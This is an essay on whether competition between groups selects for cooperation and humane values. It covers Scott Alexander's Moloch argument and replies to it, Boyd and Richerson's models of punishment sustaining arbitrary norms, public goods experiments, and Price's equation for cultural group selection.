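# Selection for Cooperation and Selection for Humane Values

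## The worry about competition and the reply from cooperation

Competitive erosion of values happens when people who give up something they care about outcompete those who keep it, so that it is lost. A factory owner who would like to pay more than the going wage may go out of business if rivals pay less. A country that would rather build hospitals may have to buy tanks instead. A common reply is that competition also produces cooperation, because groups whose members work together tend to beat groups whose members do not. How reassuring this is depends on what the cooperating groups want and how they treat their weaker members and outsiders.

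Cooperation means acting in a way that serves a joint aim or benefits other members of a group, despite some burden or risk to oneself. The aim can be anything, so soldiers who hold a line under fire cooperate, and so do a burglar and a lookout. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because others expect it and may penalise those who break it. Queuing is a norm, and in some places so is avenging an insult. Humane values are narrower than either. They give weight to the welfare and freedom of individuals, including the weak and outsiders, for their own sake.

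### Alexander's argument

Much of the recent debate is a response to *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is the ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the process that leads people into outcomes none of them wants.

His clearest example is a lake on which a thousand competing companies each run an identical fish farm. He took it from his earlier critique of libertarianism, which he later reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). Each farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

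If *k* farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, a gain of $299 however many others have done the same. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. The neighbours see the first owner to switch off earn $999 while they earn $699. Once 400 filters are off, a polluting farm earns $600, less than the $700 it earned when everyone filtered, and a farm that still filters earns $300. Yet any polluter who went back to filtering alone would lose another $299. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, since an owner earns the most by being the only one to stay out of it.

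In the story, one owner remedies this by force. He declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who doesn't run a filter, and earnings return to about $700. Under the story's arithmetic, the king could still choose not to run a filter himself, or demand other things as well.

Alexander generalises from fourteen cases, including the lake. In a competition for some good X, someone finds that giving up another value brings more X. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. The fish farmers lose only money, but in another case, rats reach an island so rich that they have time to compose works of art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the other rats do, until no rat composes anything.

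He names four things that have held the process back so far. Spare resources let people do things that do not help them compete. Physical limits make some cruelties unprofitable, because starved and sleepless workers produce little. Markets and elections reward sellers and politicians for giving people some of what they want. The fourth is coordination. He expects advancing technology to overwhelm all four unless people make an extraordinary effort.

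For Alexander, that effort is coordination on the largest possible scale. Coordination requires agreements and a means of enforcing them, and he finds both in governments, guilds, religions, friendships and criminal organisations. One well-run country would not be enough, because less scrupulous foreigners would outcompete it. He hopes instead for a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every competitor. The plan depends entirely on what the Gardener values. Alexander is aware of this, and warns that putting a human ruler above all competition risks getting a Stalin.

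### The reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that the world does not look the way the argument predicts. Going through Alexander's cases one by one, he argues that poison does not keep ending up in the coffee, that most communities get most people to pitch in, and that foragers never fully died out when farming spread. He thinks people who despair are treating every contest as if it were perfect competition, which economists define as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical goods, free entry and exit, full knowledge and no transport costs. In such a market, price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a firm that spends money on anything its customers will not pay for has to close. Few real contests are that competitive, so competitors have some resources left for what they care about.

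The list consists of observations without figures, and Alexander could accept much of it, since he regards the present as an unusually rich period in which people have resources to spare for art and kindness. Mowshowitz answers that people had plenty worth having even before that wealth arrived. But he does not expect the good record to continue against an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimising process.

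He ends by asking how so many good outcomes come about. In *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a newcomer to the online forum LessWrong answers that competition happens at many scales at once, among cells in a body, people in a group, groups, and nations, and that what helps at one scale may be ruinous at another. The newcomer imagines two tribes, the Athenians, who incline to altruism and cooperation, and the Spartans, who incline to selfishness. Within Sparta the most competitive individuals do best, until war comes, the Spartan generals cannot agree on a battle plan, and the whole tribe dies. The victorious Athenians then go a thousand years without selection for fierceness, and their united and friendly tribe falls to the much more ferocious Macedonians. The newcomer therefore claims only that cooperation is a natural adaptation in a shifting balance with selfishness.

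Biologists call this multilevel selection, meaning that selection acts at once on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves. Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of societies, gives an animal example from research by Fernandes Martins and co-authors on small shrimp-like creatures. Selection among individual males favoured heavy investment in competing for mates. But the species whose males competed hardest were ten times more likely to go extinct than those whose males competed little, so restraint helped species survive even though it involved no kindness.

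For humans, the idea goes back to Darwin. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, quote his view that a tribe whose members had a high degree of "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy" would defeat most other tribes. They argue that this competition selected customs far more than genes, because defeated people often join the victors and adopt their customs. They cite the Nuer of southern Sudan, whose marriage payments held together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore field larger forces, and they expanded at the Dinka's expense.

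In Alexander's own fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), cooperation survives this kind of pressure. A goddess of cancer urges each animal separately to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Some animals steal from the common store or hang back during the hunt, which strains the packs but doesn't break them. The goddess then turns from the individuals to the flocks.

Another blog post, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues from individual character that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can triumph if the true figure is 95%. That may be right, but the argument assumes that people already have some decency and addresses only whether it can last. The reply from cooperation also needs to address whether competition would have produced that decency in the first place.

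### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. Groups compete, and the customs of the groups that win spread.
2. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat groups whose members look after only themselves.
3. So competition between groups favours whatever makes people cooperate within groups.
4. Whatever makes people cooperate within groups also makes them humane.
5. So competition between groups favours humane values.

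The examples of Darwin's tribes and the Nuer support the first two steps, and the third follows from them. The conclusion also requires step 4, which people who give the reply seldom state. In *Moloch and multi-level selection*, the newcomer assumes it by writing "altruism/cooperation" as though the two were one trait. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that enthusiasm for group selection similarly leads people to equate it with morality itself. Pinker objects to group selection as an explanation, but readers who accept the explanation have just as much reason not to equate group selection with morality.

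Sparta is an odd choice for a tribe of egoists, because the historical Spartans were famous for discipline and for loyalty among citizens. They also lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population whom they kept down by terror. Alexander instead uses Sparta as his example of a society fit for war and wretched to live in. A selfish Sparta that loses its war illustrates step 2, but the historical Sparta is a counterexample to step 4.

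Darwin's list of virtues illustrates the same point. Of the five, only sympathy is plainly humane, and only if it extends beyond the tribe. Patriotism, fidelity, obedience and courage would help a tribe of raiders as much as any other tribe.

Defenders of the reply can allow exceptions to step 4. They could say that cooperation usually brings humane values with it, or that it does so under certain conditions, such as when a group needs willing members who are free to leave. These are serious claims, but the success of cooperative groups is not by itself evidence for them.

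Whether people manage to coordinate is one question and whether their aim is humane is another, and all four combinations occur.

| | Humane aim | Inhumane aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination fails** | Fishers who all want the northern cod to last go on overfishing, the stock collapses, and they lose their living. | Members of a gang inform on one another, and the robberies stop. |
| **Coordination succeeds** | Countries join in a vaccination campaign and eradicate smallpox. | Slaveholders, courts and legislatures in the American South together keep millions of people enslaved. |

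In many of Alexander's cases, as in the cod fishery, everyone wants the same outcome but nobody can achieve it alone, so coordination seems to be the solution. His first case, however, is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two criminals does better by informing on the other, but both do worse if both inform than if both stay silent. Alexander remarks that its best-known solution is a mob boss who threatens to shoot anyone who talks. The threat solves the criminals' problem but leaves their future victims worse off.

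Slavery in the American South is an even harder case for anyone who blames competition and sees coordination as the solution. Drawing on the historian John Moes, Alexander reports that ancient slave owners often found it profitable to pay slaves wages and let them buy their freedom. Some Southern owners kept trying similar arrangements, but officials cracked down on them. Mowshowitz concludes that the horrible treatment lasted only because governments coordinated to sustain it. The economics is open to dispute, but if Moes was right, free competition among owners would have eased some of the cruelty, and cooperation among the powerful prevented that.

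### Which values

Part of the disagreement between Alexander and his critics comes from the word "values". A value may be good, in the sense that people would be right to hold it. It may be one that humans would recognise, like honour or the love of music. Or it may leave people room to live well, as religious toleration does even under officials who care little for anyone's soul or happiness. Values often have some of these properties but not others. Everybody recognises the desire for revenge, but few people think it good. The officials who run a port may leave its inhabitants a great deal of room to live well only because they want customs revenue.

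Humane values tend to have all three properties: most people recognise them, most ethical views approve of them, and a society that holds them will usually leave its members room. But values with these properties are not necessarily humane. A society may have plenty of familiar human feeling, or be comfortable for most of its members, without giving weight to each person's welfare.

Alexander mainly fears the loss of what people would recognise as human. He expects art, science, love and philosophy to disappear, and perhaps eventually consciousness. Mowshowitz's evidence is mostly that competition leaves room for other things. For example, people caught in most traps of scarcity still have some life outside work. This is good evidence that such room exists, but it does not settle what future competitors will care about.

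The newcomer to LessWrong admits that if strongly hierarchical tribes of 250 people outlast tribes of 50 without a hierarchy, selection should favour people who are happy and effective in the larger tribes, and that people's sense of what is good adapts to the systems they live in. The newcomer finds this reassuring, but it is at least as much a reason for unease. Because the people whom the hierarchy made miserable would have left fewer descendants, the contentment of later generations would not show whether the hierarchy was decent.

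### Content, scope and motive

Cooperation can fall short of humane values in the content of its norms, in its scope and in its motive.

Content concerns which norm a group enforces. Agreement backed by force can get a lake cleaned, but it can also uphold harmful rules. Alexander, drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing any person who breaks a rule, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. All the citizens hate the arrangement, but each obeys because the others will. Richerson and colleagues qualify their own account. In the models they review, punishment reduces uncooperative behaviour if it is prosocial, meaning that it falls on people who harm the group. Something other than punishment has to ensure that it falls on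 those people.

Scope concerns who is included. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) holds that coalitions evolved chiefly because they amplified their members' power in conflicts with non-members. If he is right, warmth towards insiders and danger to outsiders may have a common origin, and greater warmth towards insiders need not make people less dangerous to outsiders. Richerson and colleagues leave more to culture. They hold that people are born ready to act as members of tribes but learn from their culture who belongs and how to deal with allies, enemies and clients. A culture could then include many people or few. It could also include some people on bad terms, as Sparta did with the helots.

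Motive concerns whether others matter for their own sake or only for what they contribute. Alexander describes a coffee plantation in Ethiopia whose owners offer tolerable wages and conditions because otherwise nobody would work there. If a baby boom brings five applicants for every job, the owners can let wages and conditions slide. If somebody invents a machine that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people do, they can dismiss everyone. Before either change, a humane owner and an indifferent one might have run the plantation the same way, and the workers could not have told which one they worked for.

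## How punishment can sustain any norm

Lawmakers in the imaginary country of electric shocks could replace the shock rule with almost any other, such as requiring everyone to plant a tree every day or burn one down. Citizens would obey either rule because each would still expect the others to enforce it.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, generalized this in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Suppose members of a group punish people who break a norm, and also punish people who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson showed that if the penalties are heavy enough, the norm can be stable however burdensome it is to follow, and whether or not it benefits the group. A norm is stable if, once most members follow it, no member gains by breaking it alone. The result therefore doesn't explain how most members came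 to follow the norm.

### Why the group's gain makes no difference

The algebra in the 1992 models is long because they follow people through many rounds of play. It is shorter in the notation of *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), a paper Boyd and Richerson wrote with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles. The paper is about costly punishment, which means taking a loss oneself to impose a larger one on someone who broke a norm.

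- *c* is what it costs a member to comply with the norm.
- *p* is the loss that an offender would suffer if every member punished. If only a share *y* of the members punish, the offender loses *p* × *y*.
- *b* is what each member gains if everybody complies. If only a share *s* comply, each member gains *b* × *s*, and this includes the offenders.

Someone who complies ends up with *bs* − *c*. Someone who breaks the norm ends up with *bs* − *py*. Since *bs* is in both, it cancels, and complying pays whenever

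*p* × *y* > *c*.

A norm's effect on the group doesn't change whether a person does better by following it or breaking it, because people who break it share its good or bad effects equally with everyone else.

Take a village where *c* = 1, *p* = 4 and half the villagers punish, so that *y* = 0.5. An offender loses 4 × 0.5 = 2 but saves the 1 they would have lost by complying, so a villager who is alone in breaking the norm ends up 1 worse off. Suppose the norm is to help clear the irrigation ditch, and each villager gains 3 if everyone helps. In a second village, the norm is to fell trees on the slope above the fields for a festival bonfire. Water running off the bare slope floods the fields, and each villager loses 3.

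| | Clearing the ditch (*b* = 3) | Felling the trees (*b* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| A villager who complies along with the rest | 3 − 1 = 2 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| A villager who breaks the norm alone | 3 − 2 = 1 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Every villager, if nobody complies or punishes | 0 | 0 |

Every villager in the second village would be 4 better off if the bonfires stopped, but anyone who stops alone loses another 1. The table leaves out the effect of one person's compliance on the total. In a village of 100, a villager's own felling harms them by 0.03, which is far too little to change the decision.

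Under both norms, a villager does better by complying only while *y* is greater than *c*/*p*, which here is a quarter. If fewer than a quarter of the villagers punish, people will let the ditch silt up as readily as they will give up the bonfires. Each village can therefore settle into either keeping its norm or abandoning it, depending on its history. Heavier penalties lower the number of punishers required. With *p* = 40, just over one villager in forty is enough. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) describes such a case when he explains the 1992 result. An aggressive gang of moralists, he writes, may keep a community from adopting beneficial practices merely because they depart from what the gang considers correct.

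The comparison also leaves out the option of moving away. A villager who could get 0 somewhere else would leave rather than stay for −4. A ruinous norm can last only among people who cannot easily leave or do not know that life is better elsewhere.

Other theorists reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022). In their model, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on whether it requires a sacrifice from the individual, not on how it affects the group.

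### Who punishes the people who do not punish?

We have assumed so far that half the villagers punish, but punishing is a burden too. Punishers spend time on it, make enemies and perhaps get hurt. Let *k* be the burden on a punisher if everyone else in the village broke the norm. If only a share 1 − *s* break it, the burden is *k* × (1 − *s*). A villager who complies but leaves the punishing to others avoids this burden and is otherwise in the same position. Economists call such a person a second-order free rider. If people copy whoever does best, punishers become rarer each time somebody breaks the norm, until fewer than a quarter of villagers punish and the norm collapses.

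In 1992 Boyd and Richerson dealt with this by supposing that punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish, including anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, and so on without end. Leaving punishment to others is then no longer an advantage. Boyd later found this solution unsatisfactory. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, he and Henrich (2001) call the endless regress cogent but compare it to "a mathematical trick", and doubt that real people carry punishment so far.

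*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) places more emphasis on this weakness. It points out that the 1992 paper also contains a model in which punishers punish only non-cooperators, and that a good deal of cooperation survives there too. It argues that the conclusion that punishment can stabilise anything is premature, because it depends on the questionable assumption that people punish cooperators for not punishing.

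In the model they prefer, the benefit does matter. A person keeps punishing because their own share of what the others then produce is worth more to them than the trouble of punishing. Nobody would enforce the bonfires for that reason. But such a person punishes only for their own gain, and the group's gain is incidental.

The 2003 paper offers another solution, which depends on a difference between following a norm and enforcing it. Following the norm always lowers a villager's payoff by *c*, but enforcing it lowers the payoff less as offenders become rarer. With *k* = 1, a punisher loses 0.1 when a tenth of the villagers break the norm and 0.01 when a hundredth do, while the loss from complying stays at 1. Once a norm is well established, second-order free riders gain very little by not punishing, so punishers disappear slowly.

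Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson simulated 128 groups. At the start, one group was all punishers, and in the others nobody cooperated or punished. Members tended to copy people who were doing better, usually in their own group and occasionally in another. From time to time two groups clashed, and the one with more cooperators was more likely to win. Copies of its members replaced the losers. Without punishment, cooperation lasted only in very small groups, because cheats multiplied within each group faster than the clashes could remove them. When members could punish, cooperation lasted in much larger groups, because punishers declined slowly enough for occasional clashes to make up the loss.

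The norm in these simulations was helpful, and the clashes favoured groups that followed it. A ruinous norm would not have this advantage, and competition between groups may eliminate it. But punishers can also survive without clashes.

Henrich and Boyd rely on conformity, the tendency to copy whatever most people do. In their model, people also tend to copy whoever does best, and a number α between 0 and 1 gives the weight of conformity. Without punishment, conformity could keep people cooperating only if α were above 0.5, which they think is much too high because no useful new practice could then spread. Far less conformity is needed to keep people punishing. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers have only occasional mistakes to punish, so they do almost as well as people who never punish. The α required is then roughly the rate of mistakes, multiplied by the punisher's loss and divided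 by the loss to the person punished. If people make mistakes one time in twenty, and the punisher loses a quarter as much as the person punished, α has to be only a little over 0.01.

It takes even less conformity to sustain the punishment of people who fail to punish, because the need for it arises only when one person cheats by mistake and another then mistakenly fails to punish them. In the model, conformity, however weak, sustains the highest level of punishment if there are enough levels, and a few can be enough. People at each lower level then punish, and people at the bottom cooperate, because they would otherwise be punished themselves.

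Henrich and Boyd use this to explain cooperation, but the benefit to the group cancels out when they compare cooperators with cheats, as it does in the village. A slight tendency to copy the majority could therefore sustain the bonfires too.

### A harmful norm in the laboratory

Economists usually study punishment with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, whatever each gave. In the usual version, the group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing. Many experiments have found that players give more when they can pay to fine one another.

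In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that giving did not benefit the group. They put 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 30 units and could put up to 20 into a shared pot. In some groups, every unit in the pot paid 0.25 to each player, so the group got back what it had put in. In others, it paid 0.2 to each player, so a fifth of every contribution was lost. If a player in one of these groups gave 10 units, all four players received 2 each, and the group was 2 units poorer.

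In half the groups, players could punish each other. After seeing what everyone had given, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The option to punish made a large difference in both games.

| Average contribution per round (out of 20) | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit pays 0.25 to each player (no gain) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Each unit pays 0.2 to each player (a loss) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

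Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Most of the fines came from players who gave more than their partners and fell on players who gave less. In the 0.2 game, players who could punish earned 10.8 units less over 20 rounds than those who could not, not counting what they spent on punishing. The extra giving accounts for this exactly, since they gave 2.7 more units a round and a fifth of each unit was lost. The norm was therefore wasteful, but the loss was small, about 43 Australian cents at the experiment's exchange rate.

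When players were asked afterwards why they had fined others, they mostly mentioned fairness or a wish to raise contributions, and hardly anyone mentioned revenge. But players who only wanted to get more money from their partners might also have said they wished to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether people shared a norm about giving.

They showed 115 new subjects the instructions for the 0.2 game, with or without punishment, and asked how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Subjects could earn an extra $10 by choosing the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinion. More than half rated giving nothing "very inappropriate", although it was the only choice that wasted no money. At least half rated each contribution above nine as appropriate. The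 ratings were similar whether or not the instructions mentioned punishment, so the players in the first experiment probably already held the norm before they played.

The norm probably comes from everyday life, where sharing usually does some good. Abbink and colleagues suggest that it could be a norm of fairness, under which people should match what others give, or a norm of generosity, under which those who have something should share it. They compare the outcome to Christmas presents, which are generous but inefficient. They also allow that some players may have acted from a personal moral conviction, regardless of what others thought, because their method cannot reliably distinguish this from a social norm.

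The norm showed signs of wearing off. Contributions began high and fell, leveling off around the tenth round in the 0.2 game. The average with punishment was only about a sixth of what players could have given. In the second experiment, Abbink and colleagues also showed some subjects the first 19 rounds of a real game before asking what would be appropriate in the last round. These subjects approved more of giving nothing than those who had seen only the instructions, but the difference was statistically significant only where the players had been unable to punish. They may have learned that giving was wasteful, or only that people had stopped expecting it.

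Among subjects who saw a game with punishment, those who had seen more fines more strongly condemned giving nothing. The correlation was strong (0.67, where 1 is perfect), but the sample was only 30 people. The correlation suggests that fines can sustain people's belief that a norm is right as well as their compliance with it. The experiment shows that punishment can keep people following a wasteful norm for longer than they otherwise would, but 20 rounds in an hour cannot show that a harmful norm would last for years. The result is weaker evidence that punishment could sustain any norm at all, because this norm was already familiar and, in most settings, a good one.

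### Punishing the generous

Some people punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the usual game, in which giving benefits the group, with students in 16 cities from Boston to Muscat. In every city, some players fined people who gave less than they did. In some cities, players imposed similar fines on people who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

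Where antisocial punishment was common, the chance to punish did little to increase cooperation. Students in Boston gave an average of 18 units out of 20 when they could punish, while those in Athens gave fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. Bryson, Mitchell and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, add that antisocial punishment tends to be more common where GDP is lower.

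If a share *z* of the villagers punish people who comply, the condition for complying becomes *p* × (*y* − *z*) > *c*. In the village with the ditch, suppose that half the villagers still punish idlers but three in ten now punish people who work. The difference in penalties is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than the burden of the work (*c* = 1), so villagers stop working and the ditch silts up. There is as much punishment as before, but it no longer supports the helpful norm.

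Antisocial punishment can occur without a norm behind it. Some players who fined generous partners may have been taking revenge for earlier fines, which they guessed generous players had imposed. Abbink and colleagues made such revenge harder in their own experiment by giving players new labels every round. Whatever the motive, the results from the 16 cities count against the idea that people who can punish will naturally do so for the common good.

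### What people choose to punish

Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain any norm if people are willing to enforce it. Real people may be more willing to enforce some norms than others. If they punish only behaviour that harms others, many bad norms would have no enforcers.

In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) tested this with 544 people online. Each participant played 25 scored rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner played by a computer. Two players who cooperated gained 10 points each, and two who defected gained nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 20, and the cooperator lost 10. After each round, participants could spend up to 3 points to take ten times as many from their partner. For some participants, 60% of partners cooperated, and for others, 40% did.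 The researchers truthfully told participants in the instructions which behaviour was more common.

Cooperators punished defectors far more often than defectors punished cooperators. If people punished whatever was unusual, the two rates would be the same when each group was in the majority. Defectors were also slightly more inclined to punish cooperators where cooperation was common, which is the reverse of enforcing conformity. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that a lone defector feels shown up by people who behave better, especially when there are many of them. A second experiment, with 495 people whose partners could not punish, gave the same pattern.

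The majority's behavior still had some effect. Cooperators punished defectors more, and participants cooperated more often, when most partners cooperated. A 60% majority is also a weak norm, and the players met in pairs. Philippsen and colleagues note that most evidence for punishing nonconformity comes from games in larger groups, where the pressure to conform may be stronger.

An earlier study also found that people do not simply enforce whatever norm their group has. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared the theory that people punish to uphold group norms with the theory that they punish to gain more from cooperation themselves. Wherever the predictions differed, people behaved as the second theory predicts.

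These findings make the claim that punishment can sustain any norm less alarming as a description of what people actually enforce. Breaking a rule about which foot to put first through a door has no obvious victim, so people would need some other reason to be indignant. They do find such reasons. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022), a review of research on punishment, includes food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can stabilise.

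But a readiness to punish defection does not ensure that punishment helps the group. In Abbink's 0.2 game, players who gave nothing looked like free riders and were punished as such, although they were the only ones who did not make the group poorer. The inclination to punish that Philippsen and colleagues found could have upheld this wasteful norm without conformity. It works well when apparent free riding harms the group, but badly when circumstances have changed or the custom was a mistake from the start.

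### Punishment outside the laboratory

Guala objects more generally that we may learn little from punishment in games about how people enforce norms in ordinary life. He accepts a narrow reading of the experiments, on which they measure how people feel about cheats. He thinks the wide reading, on which they reproduce the process that keeps people cooperating outside the laboratory, is little more than a conjecture. Researchers have run the games in small farming and foraging societies as well as in universities, but in every setting the experimenters decide in advance what the players can do. In daily life people can also complain, gossip, walk away or ask someone else to step in.

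The review *Punishment* (2019) raises a related doubt about why people pay to fine anonymous strangers. Their instincts may have evolved in groups where people usually met again and others were usually watching, so punishing earned them better treatment later. Guala thinks this kind of argument can't settle the matter without new evidence, because people in experiments distinguish between partners they will meet again and those they won't. In one longer version of the usual game, punishment became more frequent over 50 rounds.

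He looks instead to anthropology and history. He finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists sustain cooperation through costly punishment, although he concedes that the records are scarce. On his reading, several works that other researchers cite as evidence for this do not support it. He is sure that sanctions matter but doubts that the people who apply them usually sacrifice much to do so. He reports that historians who study shared resources typically find institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who carry it out.

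In reply, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012) defend the claim in their title, *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, had criticised models in which each punisher acts alone. They observed that people often join together to punish free riders, and do so when it is worthwhile. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) reports that researchers still disagree considerably about how far people punish at their own expense outside economic games, especially outside rich Western societies.

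Guala's objection applies more to the lone avenger than to the result that punishment can sustain any norm. The condition *p* × *y* > *c* includes the offender's loss but not the punisher's. If punishers lose little, people have less to gain by leaving punishment to others, and a harmful norm is easier to sustain. A penalty can be severe for the offender while everyone else loses almost nothing, as when Chinese families refused to marry their sons to women with unbound feet.

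Coordination does change which norms get enforced. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017) explains that people who punish only when enough others are willing to join in avoid most of the burden of punishing. They need to know what the others condemn, so people may all stop enforcing a norm at once if everyone knows it is unpopular. But people can be wrong about what others think, and they can agree on a harmful norm. In Abbink's second experiment, for example, the subjects expected one another to condemn the only choice that wasted nothing.

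It also matters whether people punish by refusing to cooperate or by taking something away. Guala illustrates refusal, the milder kind, with two people who deal with each other every day. Each earns 2 a day if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns nothing and the other earns 3. They could settle on one cooperating three days a week and the other cooperating on the remaining four. The first would then average about 1.71 a day and the second about 1.29. This arrangement is unfair, and worse for both than cooperating every day, but it can last because either person can stop cooperating if the other breaks it, and both would then earn only 1 a day.

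No arrangement that gave either of them less than 1 a day could survive on those terms, since that person would do better by refusing to cooperate. If small societies rely mainly on refusing to deal with offenders, as Guala's evidence may suggest, their norms can be very unequal, but members who can manage without the group have some protection. Members lose that protection when the group can seize an offender's property, or beat or kill the offender. A person may then keep obeying a norm that leaves them worse off than if they had no dealings with the group.

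## What competition between groups rewards

The villagers who cut down their trees for a bonfire each year may never stop, because anyone who stops alone is worse off. But a neighbouring village that keeps its slopes wooded and its ditches clear will have more to eat and raise more children, and after some generations its customs may be the only ones left in the valley. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection, the spread of some groups' norms through conquest, faster growth, migration or imitation. If punishment can sustain many different norms, cultural group selection may determine which of them become common.

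### Change within groups and between groups

A custom can become more common because people within each group take it up, or because the groups that already have it outgrow the others. In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two kinds of change. Let *x* be the share of a group's members who have some trait, *w* the average number of descendants each member leaves, and Δ*x* the change in the group's share over one generation. Counting each group by its size,

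(average *w*) × (change in the overall share) = Cov(*w*, *x*) + E(*w* × Δ*x*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), is positive if groups where the trait is common grow faster than groups where it is rare. The other term is the average change in the trait inside groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Each person leaves one descendant plus half the fraction of cooperators in their group, minus 0.1 if they cooperate. Descendants behave like their parents.

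| | Group with 80 cooperators | Group with 20 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants per cooperator | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Descendants per free rider | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Next generation | 104 cooperators, 28 free riders | 20 cooperators, 88 free riders |
| Share who cooperate | falls from 80% to 78.8% | falls from 20% to 18.5% |

Free riders do better in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls in each. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% (100 of 200 people) to 51.7% (124 of 240), because the more cooperative group grows faster. In Price's equation, the covariance is 0.036 and the change inside groups is −0.016. Dividing their sum, 0.020, by the average growth of 1.2 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

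The gain lasts only while the groups stay different. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, imagines a group of only altruists and a group of only egoists that exchange 5% of their members every generation. After about 40 generations the groups are practically alike, and nearly all the variation lies inside them. In the example above, migration at that rate would need only three generations to narrow the gap so much that cooperators lost more inside the groups than they gained between them. Most researchers therefore doubt that competition between groups has done much to spread genes for altruism. Spreading them this way would require very small groups, little migration and intense competition, but people in many small societies marry outside their own group.

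Geneticists call the share of all variation that lies between groups *F*<sub>ST</sub>, which is 36% in the example. A group of cooperators leaves 0.4 more descendants per head than a group with none, but cooperating reduces a person's own descendants by 0.1. Cooperators therefore become more common only while 0.4 × *F*<sub>ST</sub> exceeds 0.1 × (1 − *F*<sub>ST</sub>), that is, while *F*<sub>ST</sub> is above 20%. If *F*<sub>ST</sub> were 1%, the gain to the group would have to be more than 99 times the loss to the individual, and at 10% it would have to be more than nine times. A higher *F*<sub>ST</sub> therefore makes it easier for cooperation to spread. When Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared neighbouring populations, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure culture, they found *F*<sub>ST</sub> to be roughly ten times as high for culture as for genes.

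### Why customs stay different

People inherit their genes from two parents but can learn customs from anyone. An immigrant's child, for example, inherits the immigrant's genes but usually adopts the neighbours' customs.

Henrich describes several habits that keep groups distinct in this way. People conform and punish those who break norms. They also copy successful people, especially those who talk or dress like them, and want to fit in even when they privately disagree. He thinks punishment and the wish to fit in probably arose from cultural group selection or from genes adapting to its results, so they cannot have started the process, although they strengthen it now.

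If these habits are strong enough, everyone in a group follows its norm, and newcomers soon do too. Selection then has no variation within groups to act on, so the second term of Price's equation falls to about zero and only competition between groups remains.

Henrich illustrates this with two bands of early humans. By chance, a few members of one band can communicate by gesture, and a few members of the other can communicate by voice. Within each band, individuals benefit from using signals that others understand, so one band ends up all gesturers and the other all speakers. Both arrangements are stable, since a speaker who joins the gesturers has nobody to talk to. But speech works in the dark, through dense forest and with full hands, so the speakers' band should do better in the long run. Competition between groups can therefore replace one stable arrangement with another even if no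 individual could gain by switching alone.

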